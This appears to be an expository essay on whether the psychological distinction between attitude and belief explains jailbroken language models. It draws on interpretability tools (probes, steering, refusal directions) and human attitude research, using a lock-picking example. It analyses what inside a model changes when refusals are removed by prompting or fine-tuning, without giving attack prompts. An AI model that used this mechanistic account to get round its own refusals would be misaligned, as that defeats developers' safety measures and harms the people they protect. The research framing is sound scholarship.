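# Whether the attitude–belief distinction explains jailbroken language models

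## The claim and the terms it uses

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text how to continue whatever text it receives. The companies that build chatbots on such models also train them to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with building weapons. A jailbroken model is one that answers requests its developer trained it to refuse, whatever the cause. Such a model can still define a dangerous thing correctly, but it no longer refuses to help with it.

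Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse requests for help with opening other people's locks. Before a jailbreak, the model explains what lock-picking is but refuses to help a user get into a neighbour's flat. After the jailbreak, it gives the same explanation, perhaps word for word, but helps the user get in.

*TrojanPraise* (Xie, Song and Luo, January 2026) describes a successful jailbreak as one that preserves a model's knowledge of a concept but shifts its attitude to the concept, so that the model takes a harmful request to be benign. The vocabulary comes from social psychology, where researchers distinguish how favourably people evaluate a thing from what they believe about it, and have shown that one can change without the other. It is less clear whether this distinction explains anything about a language model. It might correspond to a real division inside the model, or it might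 only restate the known fact that the model stopped refusing.

### How a model represents text

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, usually thousands of them. Each list then passes through a series of layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, describes this process as a kind of running total, in which each layer reads the current list, computes something from it and adds the result back in. One part of the layer, called attention, brings in information from other tokens. Another part transforms each token's list separately and often supplies stored facts. A token's list at a given layer is called its hidden state.

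The word "pick" starts out as the same list of numbers in "the locksmith's pick" and "the guitarist's pick". A few layers later the two lists differ, because attention has added information about locksmiths to one and about guitarists to the other.

A list of numbers is a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. A direction is a line in that space along which some property varies, and researchers often find one by subtraction. For example, *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) finds a direction for truthfulness by taking the difference between the average hidden state for true statements ("The city of Paris is in France") and the average for false ones ("The city of Seattle is in France"). To see where a new sentence falls along that direction, one multiplies the sentence's hidden state by the direction, entry by entry, and adds up the products.

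Some properties may have no such line. Barez and colleagues treat the idea as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list exceptions, such as representations that curve or that spread over several interacting parts of the space. Models also seem to represent more properties in a hidden state than it has dimensions, a hypothesis known as superposition. If they do, the lines cannot all be at right angles to one another. If two lines meet at an angle whose cosine is 0.1, a push of ten units along one changes the reading on the other by one unit. An intervention aimed at one property can therefore also change another, so a researcher who sees both change cannot conclude that they are the same property.

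A probe, one of two standard tools for working with hidden states, is a simple classifier trained to detect a property from them. If a probe can tell from the hidden states alone whether a text is about locks, that information is present in the model. But the model may not use it. A probe might also detect whether the lock is made of brass, even if this never affects the model's answers.

Steering tests whether the model uses a direction. The researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the hidden state while the model is running (*h* becomes *h* + α*v*, where *v* is the direction and α sets the strength of the change) and checks whether the output changes as expected. If it does, the direction has some causal influence on behaviour. Barez and colleagues warn against concluding more than this, since a single intervention may change several properties at once, or produce the expected output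 by a route the model does not normally take. Finding one direction that governs refusal also does not show that the model represents refusal nowhere else.

### Training, refusal and jailbreaks

Developers build a model in stages. In pre-training, which takes most of the computing power, the model learns patterns from huge amounts of data by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Most of what it can state about pins and springs probably comes from this stage. Post-training follows. One common form is fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a smaller set of examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science of general-purpose AI, calls this "safety fine-tuning" when the aim is to make the model safer. Another common form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers become a reward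 signal.

In refusal training, the developer uses these methods to show the model examples of requests with polite refusals, or to reward it for refusing, and the weights shift until a refusal becomes the likely continuation of that sort of request. The procedure does not dictate what changes inside the model because, as Barez and colleagues point out, people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. The model might come to refuse the request about the neighbour's flat because it now places lock-picking low on some scale from good to bad. It might have learned to recognise requests that could hurt someone. Or it might just have learned to apologise in response to certain phrases. At least for a while, the model's behaviour would look the same in all three cases.

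The same uncertainty applies to jailbreaks, since a change that removes refusal could act on any of those arrangements. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines jailbreaking as using prompts designed to get past a system's safeguards. Researchers also apply the word to models that have lost their refusals through further fine-tuning, and this wider sense is the useful one for asking what changed inside a model.

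The cause still matters because a prompt does not change the model's weights, so its effects last only for that conversation. Fine-tuning does change the weights, and its effects persist. Similarly, a person who speaks warmly of lock-picking for one evening among enthusiasts has not obviously changed their attitude to it, although some psychologists accept that attitudes can vary with the situation.

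### Attitude and belief

An attitude is a person's overall evaluation of a thing, from favourable to unfavourable. Psychologists call the thing the attitude object, and it can be a physical object, a person, an act or an idea.

A belief is something a person thinks is true of the object of an attitude, for instance that it is costly or dangerous. Unlike a liking, a belief can be false.

Two people can share beliefs about something and have different attitudes toward it. They may agree that burglars pick locks, that the skill takes practice and that Japan forbids most people to own the tools, yet one belongs to a lock-picking club and the other finds the hobby distasteful. Theories differ over whether beliefs are part of an attitude or a cause of it, but cases like this are familiar.

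On these definitions, "lock-picking is harmful" states a belief, and "lock-picking is bad" expresses an attitude. The two usually go together and are easy to confuse, as Xie, Song and Luo arguably do in their description. What they call a shift in attitude is a shift towards taking the request to be benign, which a psychologist would probably classify as a change in belief. This doesn't refute their claim, but it makes it ambiguous. It could mean that the model no longer registers the harm, or that the model registers the harm but has come to evaluate the thing more favourably. Evidence for the first reading is not evidence for the second, and only the second matches the human case in which evaluation changes while beliefs stay the same.

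### Four things that could change

Testing either version requires finer distinctions than "knowledge" and "attitude". At least four things could change in a jailbroken model: factual knowledge, harm judgement, evaluation and refusal.

Factual knowledge is what a model can correctly state or use about a concept, together with the internal states that make this possible. In the running example, it includes the facts that spring-loaded pins hold a lock's cylinder still until the right key lines them up, and that picking a lock means opening it without the key. It also includes facts about harm, such as that burglars pick locks. A model may have this knowledge even if nothing inside it flags a burglar's request.

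The harm judgement is the model's internal classification of a request or concept as harmful or harmless. Requests and concepts need separate treatment. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wants Claude to weigh how likely and how severe a harm would be and whether the information is freely available. Its published guidance gives the example of a locksmith, who is more culpable for breaking into a house than for teaching a lock-picking class to someone who later breaks into one. A model that follows such guidance should treat a question about how lock pins work differently from a request for help picking a neighbour's lock, though both concern lock-picking. A jailbreak could then reverse the model's judgement of the request about the neighbour's lock without changing its judgement of lock-picking in general.

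Evaluation places an object on a scale from good to bad. It is the closest thing a model has to a person's attitude, and the hardest of the four to measure. One way to measure it is to ask the model for ratings in a setting where it has nothing to refuse. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) reports a study of this general type. The study gave 21 language models a task from cognitive science in which people had rated 751 English nouns from 1 to 7 on 14 dimensions, including "polarity" and "morality".

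Those ratings come close to evaluation, but the prompt had the form "I relate this word to" a given dimension, so "charity" and "murder" could both score high for morality. A measure of attitude needs a scale that runs from good to bad. Even then, a rating is an output that post-training can shape directly. A model might learn to rate lock-picking 2 out of 7 without that low opinion affecting what it does when someone asks for help picking a lock.

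Refusal is the act of declining, along with the internal signal that produces it. It is the only one of the four that a jailbreak changes by definition. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found distinct directions for refusal and the harm judgement, which suggests that refusal is not just the visible result of that judgement. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, also separates refusal from moral judgement.

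Changing any one of the four, while leaving the model's other internal states the same, would change the result in the lock-picking case.

| What changes | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | Gets the pins wrong, and still declines to help with the neighbour's door |
| Harm judgement | Describes the lock correctly and classes the request about the neighbour's door as harmless; it helps if its refusals depend on that classification |
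| Evaluation | Describes the lock correctly and classes the request as harmful, but rates lock-picking more favourably than before; it helps if its refusals depend on that rating |
| Refusal | Describes the lock correctly, classes the request as harmful, rates lock-picking as before, and helps anyway |

Jailbroken models are puzzling because they can correctly define a harmful activity and then help with it. This behaviour rules out only a loss of factual knowledge. It fits a change in the model's harm judgement, evaluation or refusal about equally well, so the claim that its attitude changed needs evidence beyond the jailbreak itself.

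### What an explanation would need

Researchers often use psychological terms for language models, and much of the time this does no harm. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026), a taxonomy of what these models can do, keeps terms for motivation and internal states only to the extent that they correspond to observable behaviour, either in explicit outputs or in how the system functions. Under this rule, including a term does not imply that models share the human mechanism. The rule is sensible for classifying capabilities, but the claim about jailbreaks uses the human distinction between attitudes and beliefs to explain why a model behaves as it does. To support that explanation, the distinction has to meet three requirements.

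For the distinction to explain jailbreaks, the model's hidden states must contain something that tracks how good or bad lock-picking is, separate from what tracks whether a request is harmful and whether the model is about to decline. A probe could show that this evaluation can be read from the hidden states, but steering would have to show that the model's behaviour depends on it. Without both kinds of evidence, "attitude" describes a pattern in the outputs rather than something that could produce them.

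The parts also have to be separable. The usual evidence is a dissociation, a result in which one capacity changes and another does not. Suppose that after a jailbreak the model rates lock-picking more favourably but describes locks as well as ever. This single dissociation would suggest that the parts are separable, but evaluations might just be more fragile than facts, so that almost any disturbance to the model damages them first. Fragility would be a much less plausible explanation if there were a double dissociation, in which another intervention also changed what the model can state about locks without changing its evaluation of lock-picking.

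Finally, the distinction has to yield a prediction that rival accounts do not. If the only sign of a new attitude is that the model has stopped refusing, then saying "its attitude changed" just restates the observation. The simplest rival account is that the jailbreak only suppressed the refusal signal. If so, the model should talk about lock-picking exactly as before whenever it has nothing to refuse. If its attitude changed, those conversations should change too, for example in how it rates lock-picking against other hobbies or whether it recommends a lock-picking club to a bored teenager.

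Attitudes have objects, so the change should also be mostly limited to the object of the new attitude. A person who comes to approve of lock-picking does not thereby come to approve of tax fraud. If a jailbroken model became more agreeable about everything at once, that would fit a general shift towards compliance better than a new attitude to any one thing.

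## How psychologists separate evaluation from belief

Psychologists disagree about how a person's attitude to something relates to their beliefs about it. In some theories, beliefs are part of an attitude. In others, people work out their attitudes from their beliefs, or store attitudes as separate memories that can outlast the beliefs. Which theory is right partly determines whether someone's evaluation can change while their beliefs stay the same, and what a researcher would have to find in a language model to say that the same thing had happened there.

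### Beliefs as part of an attitude

In 1960 Milton Rosenberg and Carl Hovland described an attitude as a three-part response to an object, made up of affect (feelings), cognition (beliefs and thoughts) and behaviour (what the person does or intends to do). Psychologists call this the tripartite model. A hiker's attitude to snakes, for instance, might consist of fear, the belief that many snakes are venomous and a habit of keeping to the middle of the path.

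If beliefs are part of an attitude, the whole attitude cannot change while the beliefs stay the same. The nearest equivalent is a change in feeling alone, as when a hiker stops being afraid of snakes but still believes that many are venomous. That is possible only if the components of the attitude are distinct. They may not be, because a single underlying dislike of snakes could produce the fear, the belief and the habit of avoiding them.

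Breckler (1984), in *Empirical validation of affect, behavior, and cognition as distinct components of attitude*, tested the model on people's attitudes to snakes. The first of two studies was run with a live snake in the room and used both verbal and nonverbal measures, including heart rate, which doesn't depend on how people choose to describe themselves. The correlations between the components ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. Squaring these gives the proportion of variation each pair shared, about 14% for the weakest pair and 50% for the strongest. The components therefore overlapped a good deal but were distinct.

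The second study used only verbal reports, with no snake present, and the components correlated more strongly than in the first. People may make their attitudes more consistent when they describe them, or questionnaires may make different answers look more alike than they are. Either effect would complicate studying a language model's attitudes through its answers, since those answers are all verbal reports about things that aren't present.

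Breckler's correlations also compare different people at a single point in time. They suggest that one person can be more afraid of snakes than another who has similar beliefs. Researchers would need to change a person's fear in an experiment to show that it can fall while the person's beliefs stay the same.

Some researchers doubt that feelings and beliefs are separate components. *Attitude organization and the attitude behavior relation* re-examines data that Richard Bagozzi and Robert Burnkrant used in 1979 to argue for the separation. The two-component model fits the attitude data alone, but so do plausible one-component models, and there is a good case for using a single component to predict behaviour. If one component is enough, questions about feelings and questions about beliefs measure the same quantity, and answers to one should not change much unless answers to the other do too.

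Many later psychologists kept the three ingredients but no longer treated them as parts of the attitude itself. Mark Zanna and John Rempel proposed in 1988 that an attitude is an overall evaluation, which can draw on beliefs, feelings, past behaviour or some mixture of them. Alice Eagly and Shelly Chaiken's widely used definition describes a tendency to evaluate something "with some degree of favor or disfavor" and doesn't mention beliefs. *Teachers’ Implicit Attitudes Toward Ethnic Minority Students* quotes it in a review of research on teachers.

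On this view, an attitude can change while beliefs stay the same, because the evaluation has other inputs. Suppose a woman who has always hated pythons, despite thinking them harmless, takes a job at a zoo and grows fond of the ones she handles. Her belief about the danger hasn't changed. She has probably acquired some new beliefs, such as that pythons aren't slimy, and it would be hard to prove that these didn't affect her attitude. According to the same review of research on teachers, beliefs and feelings about a group differ in content but often become active together. An experience that changes one will often change the other.

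### Attitudes computed from beliefs

Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen gave beliefs a larger role. In their expectancy-value theory, which they set out in a 1975 book, a person's attitude depends on which attributes they think an object has and how good or bad they consider each attribute to be:

*A* = Σ *b*ᵢ*e*ᵢ

Here *A* is the attitude, *b*ᵢ is how strongly the person believes that the object has attribute *i*, and *e*ᵢ is how favourably they evaluate that attribute. Belief strength can run from 0 (certainly not) to 1 (certainly), and evaluation from −3 (very bad) to +3 (very good). The formula multiplies the two numbers for each attribute and adds the results.

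Someone might hold three beliefs about nuclear power. They are 90% sure it is low-carbon, which they rate at +2. They are 95% sure it leaves long-lived waste, which they rate at −3, and 70% sure it is costly, which they rate at −1. The first row of the table gives their attitude, and the other rows show two ways it could improve.

| | Low-carbon | Long-lived waste | Costly | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
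| At first | 0.9 × 2 = 1.80 | 0.95 × −3 = −2.85 | 0.7 × −1 = −0.70 | −1.75 |
| Waste seems less bad | 1.80 | 0.95 × −1 = −0.95 | −0.70 | +0.15 |
| Waste seems less likely | 1.80 | 0.4 × −3 = −1.20 | −0.70 | −0.10 |

When the waste comes to seem less bad, the person's attitude goes from unfavourable to very slightly favourable, but all three belief strengths stay the same, so the person would still give the same answers to factual questions about nuclear power. When the waste comes to seem less likely, the person dislikes waste as much as before but doubts that there will be any. The attitude improves by 1.90 points in the first case and 1.65 in the second, so an observer who saw only the overall attitude would have trouble telling them apart. The observer would have to ask separately how likely the person thinks the waste is and how bad they think it would be.

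Expectancy-value theory therefore lets an attitude change while beliefs about its object stay the same, but only because the formula includes evaluations of other things. Those evaluations may also rest on beliefs. If the person rated waste at −3 because they thought it leaked into groundwater, a move to −1 may mean that they no longer think so. In that case, a belief about waste has changed, though their beliefs about nuclear power haven't. If the formula applies to every evaluation in turn, each change of attitude starts with a change of belief, unless people evaluate some things, such as pain, without relying on beliefs. A researcher who measures only beliefs about nuclear power may therefore miss the belief that changed.

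An attitude can also change when different beliefs come to mind. Fishbein and Ajzen limited the sum to salient beliefs, the few that occur to a person when they think about the object. If the person in the example doesn't think of the waste, their attitude becomes 1.80 − 0.70 = +1.10, a larger improvement than either of those in the table. They still hold the belief about waste and would confirm it if asked, but the question would remind them of the waste and bring back the old attitude. A researcher who asked about beliefs first could therefore miss the change.

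*Beliefs Affect Intention and Behavior* (2015) describes an unresolved dispute over whether beliefs and the evaluations attached to them fully account for attitudes. Fishbein and Susan Middlestadt argued that if researchers use the theory's own measures to predict attitudes, other factors "will explain little, if any, variance". Breckler and others held that feelings have a significant independent influence.

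In effect, the opponents add a term for feeling to the sum:

*A* = Σ *b*ᵢ*e*ᵢ + *f*

Suppose the person in the example also has a dread of radiation worth −1. Their attitude is then −2.75, and it rises to −1.75 if the dread goes away, even though their beliefs and their evaluations of the attributes stay the same. For Fishbein and Middlestadt, *f* would be close to zero. The two views are hard to tell apart in practice, because someone who dreads nuclear power will probably also rate the waste as terrible. The dread then shows up in *e*, even if it didn't come from any belief about waste.

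### Attitudes as stored links

People often know whether they like something before they have had time to weigh their beliefs about it. Russell Fazio, who developed his account from the 1980s onwards, treats an attitude as a learned link in memory between an object and an evaluation of it. The link can come from beliefs, feelings or past behaviour, and once it has formed, the person doesn't have to go back over the reasons. For example, someone can remember that a restaurant is bad long after forgetting what was wrong with the meal.

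These links vary in strength. In a 1986 experiment, Fazio and his colleagues timed how quickly people classified objects as good or bad, and took a fast answer as a sign of a strong link. The participants then saw the name of an object followed by an adjective, and judged whether the adjective was positive or negative. They classified negative adjectives faster than positive ones after seeing the name of something they strongly disliked. The task didn't require them to evaluate the object, so the evaluation seems to have come to mind automatically. The effect appeared when the adjective followed 300 milliseconds after the name but not when it followed one second after, which makes a deliberate strategy less likely.

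Schoor and Schütz (2021), in *Science-utility and science-trust associations and how they relate to knowledge*, similarly describe a belief as linking an object to an attribute such as usefulness, whereas an attitude links it to a valence (positive or negative). They point out that most of the "attitudes" toward science that researchers have studied are really beliefs about it.

If attitudes and beliefs are separate links, an evaluation could change without a change in belief, or persist after beliefs change. Suppose the restaurant hires an excellent chef, and a former customer reads the reviews and believes them. The customer may still feel slightly reluctant when walking past, because the old link is still there. This is harder to explain if people compute their attitudes afresh from their current beliefs, although a defender of expectancy-value theory could say that the bad meal came to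 mind.

Both accounts can be true of the same person. Fazio later argued that people rely on a stored evaluation when they lack the time or motivation to think, and may consider an object's attributes when they have both. The customer might walk past the restaurant on an ordinary evening but book a table after comparing menus for a birthday dinner.

Both attitudes and beliefs can be measured through quick responses or considered answers. Schoor and Schütz measured how quickly 261 university students associated science with trustworthiness and usefulness, and found only small correlations with the students' questionnaire answers about the same beliefs. Comparing a quick measure of attitude with a questionnaire about beliefs might therefore reveal a gap caused by the kind of test rather than by the difference between attitude and belief, so a fair comparison needs the same kind of test for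 both.

### Evaluative and semantic associations

In *Stereotyping and Evaluation in Implicit Race Bias*, Amodio and Devine (2006) proposed that evaluative associations, which connect a thing with good or bad, and semantic associations, which connect it with its attributes, depend on different memory systems in the brain. Part of their evidence came from people with damage to the amygdala, a brain structure involved in learning from threats. In a fear-conditioning experiment, such patients lose the bodily response to a threatening signal but keep normal semantic associations.

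The participants, white American students, took the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort faces and words as fast as they can with two keys. In one part, a student presses one key for Black faces and unpleasant words, and the other for white faces and pleasant words. Another part reverses the pairings. The score is the difference in average response time between the two parts, divided by the spread of the student's response times. If the student is faster with the first pairing, researchers infer that the student associates unpleasant things more with Black people than with white people.

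Amodio and Devine used this version to measure evaluation and built another to measure a stereotype. The second version replaced the pleasant and unpleasant words with "mental" words such as "math" and "physical" words such as "athletic". They chose traits that people generally see as positive to keep evaluation out of the stereotype test as much as possible.

In the first study, of 151 students, the average student showed both biases, but the correlation between the two scores was only 0.06. Someone with a strongly negative evaluation was about as likely as anyone else to have a strong stereotype. This result is compatible with a true correlation between about −0.10 and 0.22, which rules out a strong relationship. Two smaller studies, with about 30 and 21 students, found correlations of 0.16 and 0.02. They add little, because with 21 students a correlation of 0.02 is compatible with a true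 value anywhere between about −0.4 and 0.45.

The scores also predicted different behaviour. In the second study, students read an essay they believed a Black student had written. Those with higher stereotyping scores rated the writer as more lazy, dishonest and unintelligent. Those with more negative evaluations were less keen to befriend him, although this result fell short of statistical significance.

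The third study took place several weeks after the association tests. Students expected to work with a Black partner, who didn't exist, and rated how well they and the partner would do on various tasks. Students with higher stereotyping scores expected the partner to do relatively worse at maths and verbal questions and better at sports and popular culture. Those with more negative evaluations sat further from a chair holding the partner's coat and backpack. In both studies, the evaluation score did not significantly predict the stereotyped judgements, and the stereotyping score did not significantly predict the social distance.

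Amodio and Devine found that people's evaluation and stereotyping scores varied separately from person to person and predicted different outcomes. They call this a double dissociation, but for jailbreaks the term needs to mean that one can be changed without changing the other. The study didn't try to change either, so it makes that more plausible but doesn't show it.

The stereotype test also may not measure belief. Devine (1989), in *Stereotypes and Prejudice*, found that people high and low in prejudice knew the cultural stereotype of Black Americans equally well. People can know a stereotype without believing it, and that knowledge alone might speed up their responses on the test. If so, Amodio and Devine separated evaluation from knowledge of a stereotype but did not show that it is separate from belief.

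The predictions about behaviour deserve caution too. *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* (Meissner, Grigutsch and colleagues, 2019) reviews meta-analyses of how well implicit measures predict behaviour. One found an average correlation of 0.27 and another 0.14, and the measures added at most about 5% to what researchers could predict from questionnaires. Amodio and Devine's estimate for seating distance, a standardised coefficient of 0.44 from 21 students, is much higher and probably too high. Meissner and colleagues also distinguish liking from wanting. A student might sit further away to avoid an awkward conversation, however they evaluate the partner.

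Madva and Brownstein (2015), in *The Blurry Boundary between Stereotyping and Evaluation in Implicit Cognition*, reject the idea that evaluations and stereotypes are two basic kinds of mental state. In their view, every stereotype involves some evaluation, and every evaluation is connected to concepts and beliefs. They first point out that Amodio and Devine tried words for stereotypes about poverty, hostility and laziness but dropped them because all were strongly evaluative. Madva and Brownstein think this suggests that neutral stereotypes are unusual, and they doubt that stereotypes about intelligence and athleticism are neutral either.

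Ratings that Amodio and Devine collected partly support this. On a scale from 1 to 9, people rated the mental words 7.06 for favourability on average and the physical words 6.22. This gap was far smaller than the one between the pleasant and unpleasant words, which averaged 7.93 and 1.75. Amodio and Devine also argue that any evaluation in the stereotype test should have made the two scores correlate more, so it can't explain their low correlation.

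It could still explain why other studies found stronger relationships. Madva and Brownstein cite research in which implicit liking of women correlated at 0.59 with associating women with competence, and implicit dislike of Arabs correlated at 0.52 with associating Arabs with incompetence. *Perceived controllability of group membership does not moderate individuating information effects*, a study of how people form implicit impressions, used stereotypes in which both traits were positive. Attitudes and stereotypes were still related among its roughly 400 participants, but only weakly, with one accounting for about 4% of the variation in the other.

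Madva and Brownstein object more generally that a dissociation between two associations doesn't show that they differ in kind. People who implicitly associate Black Americans with low intelligence don't necessarily associate them with athleticism, yet nobody concludes that these two stereotypes belong to different memory systems. The tests also differed in content, since one concerned pleasantness and the other mental and physical ability. A stricter comparison would keep the content the same, for example by comparing the belief that someone is athletic with the wish that they were.

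The same objection applies to language models. If a researcher finds that a model represents the badness of lock-picking separately from its difficulty, this wouldn't show that the model has one system for attitudes and another for beliefs. The model might represent them separately only because badness and difficulty are different properties.

Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The ‘Conceptual Distance Effect’ in the Causal Effects Under Experimental Manipulation*, offer a way to reconcile the conflicting results. They suggest that some traits are conceptually closer to good and bad, and that beliefs about these traits are more strongly linked to attitudes. To measure this closeness, they asked 71 students to choose words that best described members of invented groups. The odds of choosing a word about warmth or morality were about twice those of choosing one about competence when the group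 was evaluated positively, and five to six and a half times as high when it was evaluated negatively.

When Yang and colleagues then changed how much people liked such groups, people's stated beliefs about the groups' warmth and morality changed too. Their stated beliefs about competence did not, although quick association tests did show a shift in competence. So whether beliefs change with attitudes may depend on which beliefs a researcher asks about. Someone who comes to approve of lock-picking might still believe that it takes practice but become less sure that it is harmful. If so, the belief that matters most for refusal, that something is harmful, is also one of the most likely to change when an attitude changes.

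### Evaluation as part of meaning

Older research makes the boundary between evaluative and semantic associations look less natural. In *The Measurement of Meaning* (1957), Charles Osgood, George Suci and Percy Tannenbaum described the semantic differential, a method in which people rate a concept on seven-point scales between opposite adjectives, such as good–bad, strong–weak and fast–slow. Researchers then use factor analysis to look for a few dimensions that account for most of the variation in the ratings.

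Osgood and his colleagues found three main dimensions in people's ratings of concepts: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). In one early analysis, 100 students rated 20 concepts on 50 scales. Evaluation accounted for about a third of the variation, and potency and activity for less than a tenth each. A person's ratings of a concept place it at a point in this three-dimensional space. "Snake", for example, might be rated bad, fairly strong and fairly active. Osgood treated the concept's position on the evaluation dimension as a measure of the person's attitude to it.

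If Osgood is right that evaluation is the largest part of one kind of meaning, contrasting evaluation with semantic associations would be odd. Some of the evidence Madva and Brownstein discuss also counts against this contrast, including a proposal that people slightly like or dislike even everyday objects such as chairs and clocks as soon as they see them.

Osgood was measuring connotation, though, not dictionary definitions. Two words can have almost the same position in the space without being synonyms, and the position of "lock-picking" doesn't specify that it means opening a lock without the key. A person could therefore come to see lock-picking as better without changing their definition of it or any particular belief about it. Since the three dimensions are roughly independent, they could still see it as just as strong and active. But part of what the word means to them, in Osgood's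 sense, would have changed.

The evaluative dimension may be so large partly because of the method. English has many adjectives for praise and blame, so a list of adjective scales is likely to include a lot of them. People also have to rate concepts on scales that don't literally apply, such as whether a law is sweet or sour, and may answer based on whether they like the concept. Still, researchers have found similar dimensions in other languages, and more recently inside language models, so the pattern isn't peculiar to English-speaking students.

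The accounts differ most in how they explain someone who used to oppose nuclear power and now supports it, but states the same facts about it. If people store evaluations apart from beliefs, as Fazio, Amodio and Devine suppose, the evaluation may be all that changed, and researchers looking for a changed belief might not find one. If people compute evaluations from beliefs, something in the calculation must have changed, perhaps how bad the waste seems or whether it comes to mind. If evaluation is part of meaning, the person's concept of nuclear power has changed, which might affect how they interpret a sentence about it even when nobody has asked whether they approve of it.

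## How evaluation changes in people while beliefs stay the same

Researchers have tested whether people's evaluations can change while their beliefs stay the same, for example by showing them something alongside pleasant pictures or by giving them emotional messages. Others have corrected people's beliefs and checked whether their attitudes changed too. Patients with amnesia also provide evidence, because they can keep an attitude after forgetting the reasons for it.

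### Changing liking by pairing

People usually come to like a thing more if they repeatedly see it next to things they already like, and less if they see it next to things they dislike. Psychologists call this evaluative conditioning. *From Deviant Likes to Reversed Effects* (Ingendahl, Woitzel and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a stranger who seems more appealing after appearing with a cute dog.

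The effect is well established. In *Evaluative conditioning in humans*, Hofmann, De Houwer and colleagues (2010) combined 214 studies and found an average effect of 0.52 standard deviations (*d* = 0.52, 95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.58). If two groups differed by this much, the average member of the more favourable group would give a higher rating than about 70% of the other group. The effect varied considerably between studies, and chance explained only about 30% of that variation. For instance, the effect was smaller if the thing had later appeared without the pleasant or unpleasant thing it had been paired with.

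Evaluation seems to change by itself here, since a dog provides little information about the person standing next to it, but it may change only in people who know which things were paired. Hofmann and colleagues also found larger effects in people with this knowledge. In the three experiments of *Aware and (dis)liking* (2007), liking changed only for items whose pairings participants were aware of. In two experiments that paired images with sounds, Heycke, Aust and Stahl (2017, *Subliminal influence on preferences*) found that conditioning worked for images shown for a full second, but not for images shown too briefly for most people to see consciously.

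Awareness of the pairing matters because someone who knows that the stranger appeared with a dog has acquired a belief about him. They may infer that he owns the dog and is probably kind to animals. If that is why they like him, a change in belief caused the change in evaluation, and the pairing served as evidence. This explanation would be much less plausible if liking changed without any awareness of the pairing.

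In one experiment, people's evaluations seemed to change while their beliefs stayed the same. In the surveillance task, which Michael Olson and Russell Fazio introduced in 2001, people watch a stream of words and images and press a key whenever a particular cartoon character appears. One unfamiliar Pokémon repeatedly appears beside pleasant words and images, and another beside unpleasant ones. Because participants are looking for something else, many don't report noticing the pattern. Olson and Fazio found that these participants still preferred the Pokémon that had appeared with pleasant words and images.

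Moran, Hughes and colleagues, in *Incidental Attitude Formation via the Surveillance Task*, repeated the task with 1,478 people in twelve laboratories. Over about eleven minutes, each Pokémon appeared 20 times with a pleasant or unpleasant word or image. Participants then repeatedly chose which of two pictures they preferred, and answered questions about what they had noticed. The researchers excluded everyone who seemed to have noticed the pairings and measured the preference in the rest. They did this once for each of four definitions of noticing. The effects in the table are in standard deviations.

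| Who counted as having noticed | Share of participants | Effect in everyone else | Effect in those who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who described both pairings correctly in their own words | 9% | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| People who mentioned any systematic pairing | 32% | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| People who said that one Pokémon appeared with good things and another with bad | 49% | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| People who said this and also identified which was which | 28% | 0.05 | 0.37 |

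Of the four estimates for people who hadn't noticed the pairings, only the effect of 0.12 was statistically significant. It was based on Olson and Fazio's original definition of unawareness, which probably includes some people who noticed part of the pattern. Olson and Fazio replied that the effect went in the expected direction in at least nine of the twelve laboratories under every definition. They also argued that the stricter questions could exclude people who never noticed the pairings but guessed them correctly from their new preference. The four estimates don't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't rule out conditioning without awareness. But any such effect is small. If it is 0.12, a laboratory that tested 150 people would have about a 31% chance of detecting it.

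Ingendahl and colleagues found that a common memory test is biased against finding conditioning without awareness. Participants say whether a thing appeared with something positive or negative, and the pairing counts as remembered if their answer agrees with how most people rate the paired item. Someone with a severe dog allergy might remember seeing a stranger with a puppy, answer "negative", and dislike the stranger because of the puppy. Since most people rate puppies positively, the test would misclassify this person as unaware, and their dislike would count as evidence against unaware conditioning. The researchers corrected for people's own reactions in four experiments with 502 participants and still found no sign of conditioning without awareness.

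Evaluative conditioning therefore seems to involve at least one new belief, about which things appeared together, and it may involve no others. A participant who remembers that a Pokémon appeared with the word "terrific" need not conclude that it is strong, rare or good at fighting. But Moran and colleagues didn't ask about such things, and they deliberately chose unfamiliar Pokémon, so their participants would have had few earlier beliefs to keep. Experiments of this kind show how people form an attitude to something new. They provide less evidence about whether someone who knows a lot about lock-picking could come to like it without revising any of that knowledge.

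Participants who notice the pairings may also work out what the experimenter expects and answer accordingly, as Ingendahl and colleagues point out. Their answers could then shift without any change in their beliefs about the Pokémon or their liking for it.

### Emotional and factual messages

Outside the laboratory, most attempts to change attitudes use words. An anti-smoking campaign can give statistics about lung cancer or describe a child at a parent's funeral. If an emotional message changes attitudes in a way that a factual one doesn't, feelings may affect attitudes directly as well as through beliefs.

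How an attitude formed seems to affect which kind of persuasion changes it. In two experiments, Kari Edwards created some attitudes by arousing a feeling before giving people information, and others by giving the information first. She then tried to change them by emotional or factual means. The content was the same in each case, and only the order differed. *The Interplay of Affect and Cognition in Attitude Formation and Change* (1990) reports that attitudes that began with a feeling changed more under emotional persuasion than under factual persuasion, while attitudes that began with information changed equally under both.

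Everyone received the same information, so the facts alone can't explain the difference. But people might have drawn different conclusions from them. Someone who already feels uneasy about a product could read "contains preservatives" as a warning, while someone who feels fine about it might take it to mean that the product keeps well.

In experiments published in 1999, Leandre Fabrigar and Richard Petty also found that persuasion worked better when it matched the basis of an attitude. Smith and De Houwer (2015) applied this principle to smoking in *Hooked on a feeling*. They expected smokers' attitudes to depend mostly on feelings, and so to change more in response to an emotional message than to one that appealed to reasoning. In four studies, smokers read one of two short anti-smoking messages, which other smokers had rated about equally strong.

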